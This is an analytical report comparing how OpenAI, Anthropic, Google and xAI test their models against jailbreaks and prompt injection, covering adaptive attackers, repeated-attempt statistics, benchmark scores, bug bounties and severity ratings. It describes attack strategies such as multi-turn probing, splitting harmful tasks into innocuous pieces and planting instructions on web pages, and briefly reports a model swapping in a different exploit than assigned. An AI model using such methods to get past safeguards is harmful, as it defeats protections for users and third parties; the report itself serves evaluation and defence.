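A real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. A fixed set of prompts for the library's chatbot might include a request to rewrite the last chapter as a school play. If the chatbot refuses, that prompt has failed and the test moves to the next one. An adaptive attacker would continue the conversation, perhaps by asking which actors will need a prison uniform.

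OpenAI's adaptive attackers, derived from internal red-teaming exercises, probe the model, respond to its answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI scores the model's responses by whether they could meaningfully help with something harmful. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no such help in any of them.

Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI considers this promising evidence that its robustness training generalises, because the attackers were held out and "quite different" from those used in training. The test is also less vulnerable to the selection effect, because the attackers adapted to Astra's own answers, whereas an earlier model's weaknesses had shaped the prompts in the fixed set. Some of the effect may remain, since OpenAI derived the attackers from exercises that could have involved earlier models.

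OpenAI presents the results as a curve, with the defender success rate falling as the budget grows. The shape of the curve matters as much as its height, because two models with the same score at a budget of one could have very different scores at a budget of 100. If the curve drops at first and then levels off, the model has some weak spots that attackers find quickly, but they gain little by persisting. If it keeps falling towards zero, a patient attacker will eventually succeed with almost any request.

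The Astra results don't automatically apply to the models that most people use. ChatGPT has used GPT-6 Sol for paying customers and GPT-6 Luna for free users since 7 October 2026, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Both models had a higher defender success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget that OpenAI tested, though Luna's broader refusals may account for part of its lead. These results come from OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), whose contents list has a heading for multi-turn jailbreak tests but none for a fixed set. If OpenAI has dropped the fixed set, that is reasonable, because the adaptive test is more realistic.

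Robustness can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in November that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, approves of the plain disclosure and adds that the change only partly made up for the decline. Moving a refusal boundary makes a model refuse a wider range of requests, so fewer disguised ones get through, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise disguises and probably increases over-refusal.

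### What Anthropic and Google test instead

The contents list of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests, tests of malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, and a long section on prompt injection, but it has no heading for a jailbreak score like OpenAI's. The multi-turn tests come closest to OpenAI's adaptive attackers, since a harmful purpose can emerge gradually in both.

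The results of these tests vary by subject. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did better than Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance. A single average could have hidden both changes. OpenAI's fixed set has separate scores for biology and cybersecurity but does not cover surveillance.

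Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has about four pages on "adversarial robustness". According to its contents list, roughly two cover the method, one covers cybersecurity, and one covers chemical and biological harm. The method's heading mentions jailbreak "severity" as well as robustness, which suggests that Google considers how dangerous a successful jailbreak's output is.

It would be useful to report severity alongside a success rate. Otherwise, a jailbreak that produces a paragraph about a toxin found in any pharmacology textbook counts the same as one that supplies a step an attacker had failed to work out for months. But someone would have to decide what counts as textbook knowledge, and a lenient grader could make a poorly defended model look safe.

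These tests can't be used to rank the three developers on jailbreaks, because each company used its own attacks and its own definition of success. The security company Gray Swan runs one set of jailbreak tests on models from many developers (discussed in a later section).

### How repeated attempts change a score

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

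1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks succeeded against Astra on 8.5% of the prompts in the fixed cybersecurity set. At that rate, the formula gives an attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and more than 99.9% in 100. For the biology set, where the rate was 2.7%, the chance is 24% in ten attempts and 94% in 100. A defender success rate above 90% can therefore greatly overstate how safe a model is against a persistent attacker.

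Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula can be badly wrong, mainly because some targets are harder than others. If an attack always works in one of ten scenarios and never works in the other nine, its average success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 200. The formula gives 65% after only ten. When attempts are independent within each scenario but the scenarios differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula always overstates the average chance of a breach over repeated attempts.

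Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how large the error can be. Testers attacked the model with prompt injection while it operated a computer through a graphical interface, using extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula gives that rate after only eight attempts and near certainty long before 200. If the reported rate is an average over scenarios, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of them.

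An attacker who studies each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The scored tests leave out account bans, so 100 attempts may be more than some real attackers would get.

Developers can't separate these effects by calculation, so they need to measure success at several budgets. Both companies have done this for some tests. A score at a single budget is much less useful, and one without a stated budget may be impossible to interpret.

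### Why Astra has injection scores of both 99.79% and 8.5%

Training a model to refuse harmful users does little against indirect prompt injection, because the user's request is harmless and the hostile instructions come from a third party. The agent has to use the information in a web page or email while ignoring any instructions hidden there.

OpenAI reports two results for Astra on such attacks. On its internal test, the defender success rate rose from 96.23%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79%. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. (It is a coincidence that Astra also failed on 8.5% of the fixed cyber prompts. That rate was for single prompts, whereas Gray Swan's already allows for 15 attempts.)

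The table converts OpenAI's internal scores into attack success rates, and its last two rows apply the repeated-attempts formula to them.

| | OpenAI's internal test | Gray Swan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | Public red-teaming competitions |
| What the score counts | Individual queries | Scenarios, each with up to 15 attempts |
| Safeguards | OpenAI doesn't specify | On |
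| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 independent attempts | 43.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 15 independent attempts | 3.1% | 8.5% |

Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when both tests are compared over 15 attempts. A per-query failure rate of 0.21% would become 3.1%, which is below Gray Swan's 8.5% but of the same order of magnitude. If every scenario were equally difficult, Gray Swan's 8.5% would correspond to a failure rate of about 0.6% per attempt, or a defender success rate of 99.4%.

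The attacks account for at least some of the remaining difference. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The attacks are designed to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system, or send money without permission. Gray Swan collected them from competitions it held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, which its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes as public. OpenAI's internal attacks come from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist injection.

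That overlap may explain why failures fell by a factor of 18 on the internal test but by a factor of only about three on Gray Swan's. The internal test was apparently the harder of the two for Sol, since 3.77% per query would become 43.8% over 15 independent attempts, but the easier one for Astra. This pattern would be expected if part of Astra's gain came from learning GPT-Red's methods in particular, though differences in difficulty between scenarios could also produce some of it. Gray Swan's result is still the better guide to how Astra would fare against attackers outside OpenAI.

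The gap is slightly more striking because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled, which should have lowered the attack success rate. OpenAI does not specify these safeguards when it reports the result, so readers can't tell from the 8.5% figure how much of the protection came from the model and how much from the systems around it.

An average of 8.5% can also mean very different levels of risk for individual users. In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 scenarios, a model might fail 17 every time and the other 183 never, or it might fail all 200 occasionally. In the first case, most people would be quite safe, but anyone whose work resembled one of the 17 scenarios would have almost no protection. A company deciding whether to let Astra read its incoming email would learn much more from a breakdown by type of task than from the average.

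OpenAI reports a defender success rate of 99.99% against *direct* prompt injection, which comes from the user. It calls the test saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. It has already retired two older injection tests for that reason.

### One planted instruction and many victims

The number of attempts means something different for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Someone seeking a jailbreak needs only one model to comply and usually tries repeatedly, while someone who hides an instruction on a popular web page tries it once on every agent that visits. If 10,000 agents read the page and the instruction succeeds 0.21% of the time, it will compromise 21 of them on average. That average holds even if the attempts are strongly correlated, although the page might then compromise no agents most of the time and hundreds occasionally.

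The models most ChatGPT users have are less resistant to indirect injection than Astra. 鲍 reports defender success rates of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, which is slightly below the previous generation's 96.23%. If OpenAI used the same test for all three models, an attack that compromised 21 of 10,000 Astra agents would compromise about 287 Sol agents and 420 Luna agents. On direct injection, Sol scored 99.99% and Luna scored 99.79%, the same figure as Astra's for indirect injection.

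These rates apply only to attacks, and most web pages contain none, so ordinary users will encounter far fewer failures than the rates might suggest. But attackers choose where to put their instructions, and they have good reason to choose pages that many agents read or documents that a valuable target is sure to open.

### Anthropic's results by product surface

Anthropic divides its prompt injection tests by "surface", the kind of environment in which the agent works. The Sonnet 5 card has a section on external red-teaming, followed by one on adaptive attackers that covers a live bug bounty, then coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic's newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems, according to Mowshowitz's commentary.

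The bounty pays people for success, so they will look for methods that the test's designers did not think of, and they can keep working on whichever surface seems weakest. Neither a fixed benchmark nor an automated attacker provides this. However, the bounty's results are harder to compare over time because the success rate depends on who takes part, how much Anthropic pays and how long the bounty runs. A lower rate could mean a stronger model or less interested attackers.

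The results for Opus 4.6 show why it is useful to report attack success separately for each surface. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent that works from screenshots may encounter far more text from strangers than one confined to a code repository, and it has to distinguish that text from its user's instructions. If Anthropic had published only an average, a company planning to use Opus 4.6 for clerical work might have greatly underestimated the risk, while a software company might have overestimated it.

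The same results include a rare direct comparison of attacks with and without safeguards. After 200 attempts on the graphical interface, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards prevented more than a quarter of the breaches, but a persistent attacker would still have succeeded more than half the time.

Anthropic's newer models have done much better. The technology news site The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers also don't choose their methods at random from the developer's list. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's claim of near immunity applies only to the company's own software, so a browser agent that another company builds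 on Opus 5 might be less secure.

Anthropic does not always make clear what it means by "safeguards" in its model cards. It says that its Sonnet 5 results come from the final version of the model and "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. Because this statement comes just after a description of a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, the word could mean the model's safety training, the content filters around it, or both. Anthropic is clearer in the Opus 5.5 card, where it says it tested malicious use of agents without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

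Opus 5.5's results also show that resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious users are separate abilities. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reports. But as an agent, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Companies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the model depending on whether they worry more about hostile web pages or about their own customers.

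### The benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic share

Both companies report the attack success rate for 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, the only attack test in this section that allows a comparison between them. The Anthropic figures below come from The Decoder's account of the Opus 5 card.

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
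| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

All four Claude models did better than Astra, the newest model in the table. Attackers succeeded about four times as often against Astra as against Opus 5. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic described its result as the lowest yet on the benchmark, and Opus 5 improved on it a month later.

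The small differences mean little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the 0.2-percentage-point gap between them must come from their safeguards or from chance. The 5.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Astra is too large to dismiss.

The difference between the two companies' results could still come partly from the test itself. OpenAI specifies a set of 1,810 attacks, while The Decoder gives no number for Anthropic's, so the companies may have used different versions of the benchmark. They may also have run their models with different safeguards or reasoning settings. Another form of the selection effect is also possible. If more of the attacks that Gray Swan kept from its competitions had originally succeeded against GPT models than against Claude models, the benchmark would be harder for OpenAI's models. Gray Swan could settle most of these doubts by running every model on one version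 and stating which safeguards were active.

The comparison also covers only indirect injection, so it provides no evidence about which company's models better resist a user who wants help with a weapon. A single model can be much better at resisting one than the other, as Opus 5.5 shows.

### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A score near zero can mean that a model is very secure or that the attacks are outdated. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, uses harder attacks to try to tell which is true. PromptArmor gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and builds its attacks from methods it has found in real incidents. It then checks whether the attacker achieved something damaging, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

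PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits commercially when models look vulnerable, and it chose which attacks to include, so its success rates are no more neutral than a developer's own. But one successful attack is enough to show that Carbon was vulnerable, even if every attack on other benchmarks failed. If PromptArmor's claim is correct, a Google customer who relied on any other injection benchmark would have missed this weakness.

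OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A developer that expects attacks to keep changing has good reason to replace saturated tests, but outsiders then can't track its progress by comparing new scores with old ones. Running both the old and new tests on at least one model would show how the two sets of scores relate. OpenAI partly does this when it runs its current tests on older models, though the selection effect then makes those models look worse than they did when they were new.

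## Red-teaming of the model together with its filters

Even a new benchmark contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, and OpenAI's jailbreak scores also leave out the content filters. These tests don't measure how long a determined attacker would need to get past the finished product. To estimate that, developers have people and programs search for new attacks on the model and its filters together. OpenAI and Anthropic describe such searches in their system cards, in much more detail for hacking than for biological weapons.

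The developer first chooses a set of forbidden tasks, then decides who will attack the system and how much of its defences they may see. It sets a rule for what counts as a successful attack, fixes the weaknesses that testers find, and attacks the repaired system again. The rule for success needs the closest reading, because under a strict rule a developer can truthfully report that testers found no jailbreaks even if the testers obtained some forbidden help.

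### Why universal jailbreaks are the main concern

An attacker trying to break into a company's network needs help with many steps. Suppose there are 12, and getting past the safeguards takes three days for each. With a separate jailbreak for every step, the attacker needs 36 days, during which the developer may notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak, which works for every step, would be quicker even if it took 20 days to find, and the attacker could post it online for others to use without finding their own.

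OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one, while Anthropic requires it to unblock "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". A method that worked on a third of the forbidden tasks could therefore be universal under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Both companies also look for narrower attacks, and OpenAI records those that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

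Neither company promises its safeguards are unbreakable. Anthropic expects its cyber filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is easier to check than OpenAI's aim of making attackers spend considerable time. But several days is modest for a model that anyone can use, since a criminal group could pay for that much expert work. Anthropic says it will update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

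### What testers attack and how much they can see

For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a series of realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, creating ransomware or compromising a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. This is a sensible control, but it means the tests include little of the work that only Fable can do. The filters might do better on such work, because longer tasks give them more chances to detect an attack, or worse, because unfamiliar tasks may look less like the filters' training examples.

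Filters can also flag a long task only after the model has done part of the work. Anthropic ran ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the filters in this test.

OpenAI developed three biology scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, and uses them to test its safeguards across the stages of making a weapon. It keeps the scenarios secret because they could help an attacker, but it showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

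Testers' access to the safeguards varies widely. OpenAI's own red-teamers could often read Astra's written reasoning and the internal policies that its safeguards apply. Four private firms had "grey-box" access, a partial view of the system's workings, through a special interface that reported which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Without that information, a tester might spend days rewording a request that the model would answer but a filter would always block.

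Participants in Anthropic's bounty had less access than many real attackers. They couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation to the point before a block. Testers' failure is much stronger evidence that the defences work if the testers could see those defences and use every tool that a criminal would have.

### OpenAI's two-step rule for severity

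OpenAI asked the four firms to find jailbreaks that unlock behaviour its policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. It grades each jailbreak first on *coverage gain*, which is how much of that behaviour the jailbreak unlocks. If there is a gain, OpenAI then measures *capability degradation*, which is how much ability the model loses while the jailbreak is in use.

OpenAI needs the second step because an attack can get past the safeguards but make the answer less accurate. Suppose a reader finds that the library's chatbot will reveal any ending if it has to answer in rhyming couplets. The trick works on every novel, so the coverage gain is large. But having to rhyme makes the chatbot name the wrong murderer in seven books out of ten, so this jailbreak is less serious than one that reveals every ending correctly.

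For hacking, OpenAI first tries a jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench, then runs the full benchmark to measure how much ability the model loses when jailbroken. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 signs of progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. According to OpenAI's September post, Astra scores 100% with the looser safeguards of Daybreak Blue. If a jailbroken Astra scored 30%, the loss would be 70 percentage points.

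ExploitBench is an imperfect measure for this purpose. OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is inflated because the model had already encountered some of the flaws. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. A jailbroken model might also score well from memory even if the jailbreak had badly damaged its reasoning. OpenAI would then overestimate the danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

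The benchmark could also cause the opposite error, too low a rating, because it covers only a single component of a browser. A jailbreak that unlocked ransomware but not browser exploits might do poorly in the first screening. OpenAI names no equivalent benchmark for biology. It also doesn't state how large a coverage gain must be, or how much ability the model must keep, for a jailbreak to meet its criteria.

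### What the searches on Astra found

OpenAI's in-house teams first ran regression tests, repeating known jailbreaks to check that earlier fixes still worked. They found "no material regressions", and none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The teams then systematically varied the known attacks, which tests whether a fix blocks the method or only one wording of it. These variations produced no successful exploits on the benchmark either.

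Automated searches for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and says it continues to test those protections with new and adapted attacks. The four private firms found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria.

OpenAI's programs thus appear to have succeeded where four professional firms failed. One likely reason is that OpenAI's own red-teamers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which OpenAI says gave them a significant advantage. The firms might also have attacked a version that OpenAI had already fixed.

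But the two results may not conflict, because OpenAI reports them by different standards. The in-house attacks obtained "exploit-development assistance", and OpenAI doesn't specify whether any of them would have met the criteria it applied to the firms' attacks. The firms may also have found jailbreaks that didn't meet those criteria. Their result is good evidence that severe jailbreaks of Astra are hard to find with grey-box access, but it doesn't show that the safeguards stopped everything the firms tried.

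OpenAI is unusually specific about its in-house effort, reporting that one measured portion of the automated red-teaming used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips would take a little over eight days to do that much work. The figure covers only the computation that the model under attack used to respond, not the computation used by the programs attacking it, so the full effort was larger.

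The figure would be far more useful with a count of the jailbreaks found. Each took an average of 50,000 GPU-hours if that portion of the search found four, but only 500 if it found 400, which would make the safeguards look much weaker. A count would also let readers judge whether jailbreaks were becoming harder to find from one model to the next, although a fair comparison would have to allow for the fact that OpenAI's attack programs are becoming more efficient. Publishing the count would give an attacker very little practical help.

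OpenAI does not name the four firms or say how many hours they worked. It describes them as experienced organisations that have tested several of its launches and refined their methods over time. That experience probably makes them better attackers, but it also means they rely on OpenAI for repeat business. Because the firms are unnamed, readers can't look up how often they have broken other systems.

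### Anthropic's bounties and their thousand hours

Anthropic and Gray Swan ran two competitions, one public and one private, that paid people for jailbreaking the cyber safeguards. By 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's release, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attacks succeeded on individual tasks. Both tasks were simpler ones with more legitimate uses, and both attacks needed wording or tools tailored to the question.

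The public competitors, however, attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable. Its safeguards were similar, combining the same classifier with an activation probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data but for Opus. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are not identical. An attack that fails on one might therefore work on the other.

Only the private competitors attacked Fable itself. None of their 2,000 submissions succeeded, and Anthropic then began paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested in such a difficult task. Attempts in the public competition took about 36 seconds on average. At that pace, 2,000 submissions would take only 20 hours, though the private competitors may well have spent longer on each.

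Competitors could write the Claude model's system prompt and let it call other AI models, as long as the Claude model did the essential intellectual work. Without that condition, a competitor could have won by having a less protected model write the ransomware and using Claude only for minor edits.

In a later statement about access to Fable and Mythos, Anthropic gave a larger total. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. (A later section covers the government testers, who did find narrower attacks.)

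### What the private firms and Anthropic's own attacker achieved

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusal training. It could exchange up to 400 turns with the target model, go back or start again after a block, and split a task into harmless-looking pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

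That is a large improvement against the same attacker. Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses, but it doesn't say whether those were the tasks that Fable completed. The attacker was also a weaker model than its target, so a criminal with access to a stronger model might do better.

Among the outside firms, Trajectory Labs got furthest. It tested a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's and found a strategy that let the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Those five days are the most direct evidence in either company's card of how long a change to the safeguards delays an attacker.

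Trajectory Labs also spent roughly five days trying to build a universal jailbreak with a known technique. It failed, but it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware, without success. It reported that once enough pieces of the work had appeared, the filters reacted to the overall pattern and not only to suspicious words. A third firm, ALICE, found that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the set tasks.

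A fourth partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested the launch version of Fable's filters with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. This was probably the easiest of the outside tests to pass, because a developer can train its filters on any public jailbreak. Trajectory Labs did get answers to single questions from the similar system, so this result is only weak evidence that Fable's filters would stop new attacks.

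Most of these tests counted an attack as successful only if the model completed a whole task. This standard suits hacking by an AI agent, where the danger is that the model does the work, but it suits other threats less well. An experienced hacker may need only three or four answers from the model to finish a cyberattack alone, and someone trying to make a biological weapon has to do the laboratory work by hand anyway.

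Anthropic runs a separate bounty on its biological filters. Developers need to repeat any search for jailbreaks after a large change to a filter, even a change made for users' convenience. For example, an attack that failed in June could conceivably get through the narrower biology filter that Anthropic introduced in August.

### How Anthropic and Google rate a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

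- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different hacking tasks does it work?
- How little effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the method?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the weakness can't be fixed quickly, but they may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets a 0 regardless of the other answers.

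Anthropic and OpenAI both consider a jailbreak's breadth and usefulness, but they measure usefulness against different baselines. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with other available tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe, but one that does so today rates 0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw. OpenAI compares the jailbroken model with the same model's normal ability, so its measure of lost ability would not depend on the date in this way.

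Anthropic's baseline is the better guide to how much harm a jailbreak could cause, but a worse guide to how well the safeguards work. If a competitor released an equally capable model with hardly any protections, a jailbreak of Fable would add less to what attackers could already do, so the jailbreak's rating would fall even though Fable was no harder to break. Similarly, a jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence can score 0 on the fourth question, then get the full score as soon as someone posts the method online.

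How much a bypass matters also depends on which requests count as harmful. Anthropic's filters block many low-risk requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin. An attack that unlocks only these doesn't greatly concern the company, which is probably why it was calm about the inconsistent blocking that ALICE found. In June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as proof of a Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that they showed no jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

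Google rates jailbreak severity for Gemini 4 Argon in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, but its coverage tests also include radiological and nuclear weapons. Severity testing in either area would probably reveal a universal jailbreak, but it might miss a weakness specific to nuclear questions. Google's report puts its sections on independent external testing with the assessments of Argon's capabilities, not in the chapter on misuse safeguards, so "external safety testing" doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders attacked the filters.

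A shared scale would remove some of these difficulties. Anthropic is developing its draft with its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating system. If both adopted the same scale, "no jailbreak above level 2" would mean much the same in either company's card.

### Effort and results compared

Both companies' searches concerned mainly hacking. In the table, "narrow" means that a jailbreak worked only on particular tasks.

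| Search | Disclosed effort | Access | Rule for success | Found | Repaired | Testers named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, in-house | 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion | Model's reasoning and safeguard policies | Help with exploits, for the new methods | Several; no count | Protections added; no count | In-house |
| Astra, four private firms | Not given | Grey-box | Coverage gain with ability kept | None that met the rule | Not applicable | No |
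| Opus 4.8 with similar filters, public bounty | About 1,000 hours | No API or rewinding | Completing a task | No universal, 2 narrow | Not stated | Organiser only |
| Fable 5, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No API or rewinding | Completing a task | None | Not applicable | Organiser only |
| Fable 5, automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Rewinding and restarting | Completing a short task | 5% of tasks completed | Work continuing | In-house |
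| Opus 4.8 with similar filters, Trajectory Labs | About 10 days on the launch version | Custom software | Completing a task | No universal, several narrow | Not stated | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 with similar filters, 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Not stated | Creating ransomware | None | Not applicable | Yes |

Anthropic discloses more about its testers and their hours, while OpenAI gave its testers more insight into the defences. Neither company reports how many weaknesses it repaired or how long the repairs took. Those figures would be useful because attackers can use a jailbreak until it is fixed. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks, and Anthropic accepts reports through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers, but neither company publishes a repair time for jailbreaks handled this way.

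### What "none found" shows for a given effort

A search that finds nothing can't prove that no universal jailbreak exists, but it can set a rough lower limit on how hard one is to find. Suppose that testers need m hours on average to find one, and that every hour of work has the same chance of success. The probability of finding none in T hours is then:

P(none) = e^(−T/m)

With 1,000 hours of work and an average of 330, this probability is about 5%. The public bounty's result is therefore unlikely if the average is much below 330 hours, but consistent with any higher average. Ten people working 40 hours a week would work 330 hours in less than a week. If the "thousands of hours" in Anthropic's later statement meant 3,000, the lower limit on the average would rise to about 1,000 hours, which the same ten people would reach in two and a half weeks.

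Shorter searches show much less. 10a Labs' 20-hour search makes an average time to success below about seven hours unlikely, but only for ransomware. The private bounty on Fable would set a similar limit if its 2,000 submissions did take 20 hours.

The formula treats all hours as equal, but a thousand hours from casual competitors may be less useful than 50 from specialists who know how the filters work. Unlike the bounty's competitors, real attackers can automate their attempts through the API, but they also risk losing their accounts. The chance of success also changes over time. Testers usually find the easy attacks first, so the next hundred hours may be less productive than the previous hundred, until someone invents a new kind of attack that makes many systems easier to break at once.

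Hours also need to be converted into a measure that matters to an attacker, such as money. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, reported its July results in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. That sum would deter most people acting on a whim, but it would be a minor expense for a gang that expects to collect millions in ransom.

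## Developers that disclose little, and models with downloadable weights

An attacker who finds Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol too hard to break can turn to another model. xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse Spark and several models that anyone can download are also highly capable, and their developers disclose very different amounts about how they prevent misuse.

### Late and missing cards

Developers have released some models without a safety document. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report on it, and OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and still had not published a system card eight days later, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

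OpenAI's reason is more convincing for weapons than for prompt injection, because a model that adds nothing to what terrorists can already do may still leak a customer's files when it reads a web page containing instructions to do so.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, describes the versions on sale by then. Their protections included standing instructions in the system prompt that, according to xAI, greatly reduced harmful answers. Someone who used Grok 4 in July can't tell from the card whether those instructions were already in place.

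A report can also be published on time but contain little detail. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro had only a short passage on safeguards. Google published its much longer report on Gemini 4 Argon on the day it made the model widely available, although vetted security teams had access earlier. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model.

### Where Grok has filters

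xAI calls itself SpaceXAI in its newest documents. In the Grok 4 card, it said it had deployed narrow filters against biological and chemical weapons "across all product surfaces". According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, Grok 4.6 has input and topical filters "on some deployment surfaces". SpaceXAI doesn't list them. It offers Grok 4.6 through its API, its coding tool, the code editor Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several resellers, and a company that buys access from one of these can't tell from the card whether the filters are included.

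SpaceXAI's filters seem to check mainly what users send. *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes safeguards that reject harmful requests "before they ever reach the model", but doesn't describe a filter that can stop an answer partway through, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's can.

Two months after the dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits, SpaceXAI also promised never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". The promise rules out both secretly weakened answers and a visible fallback like Anthropic's.

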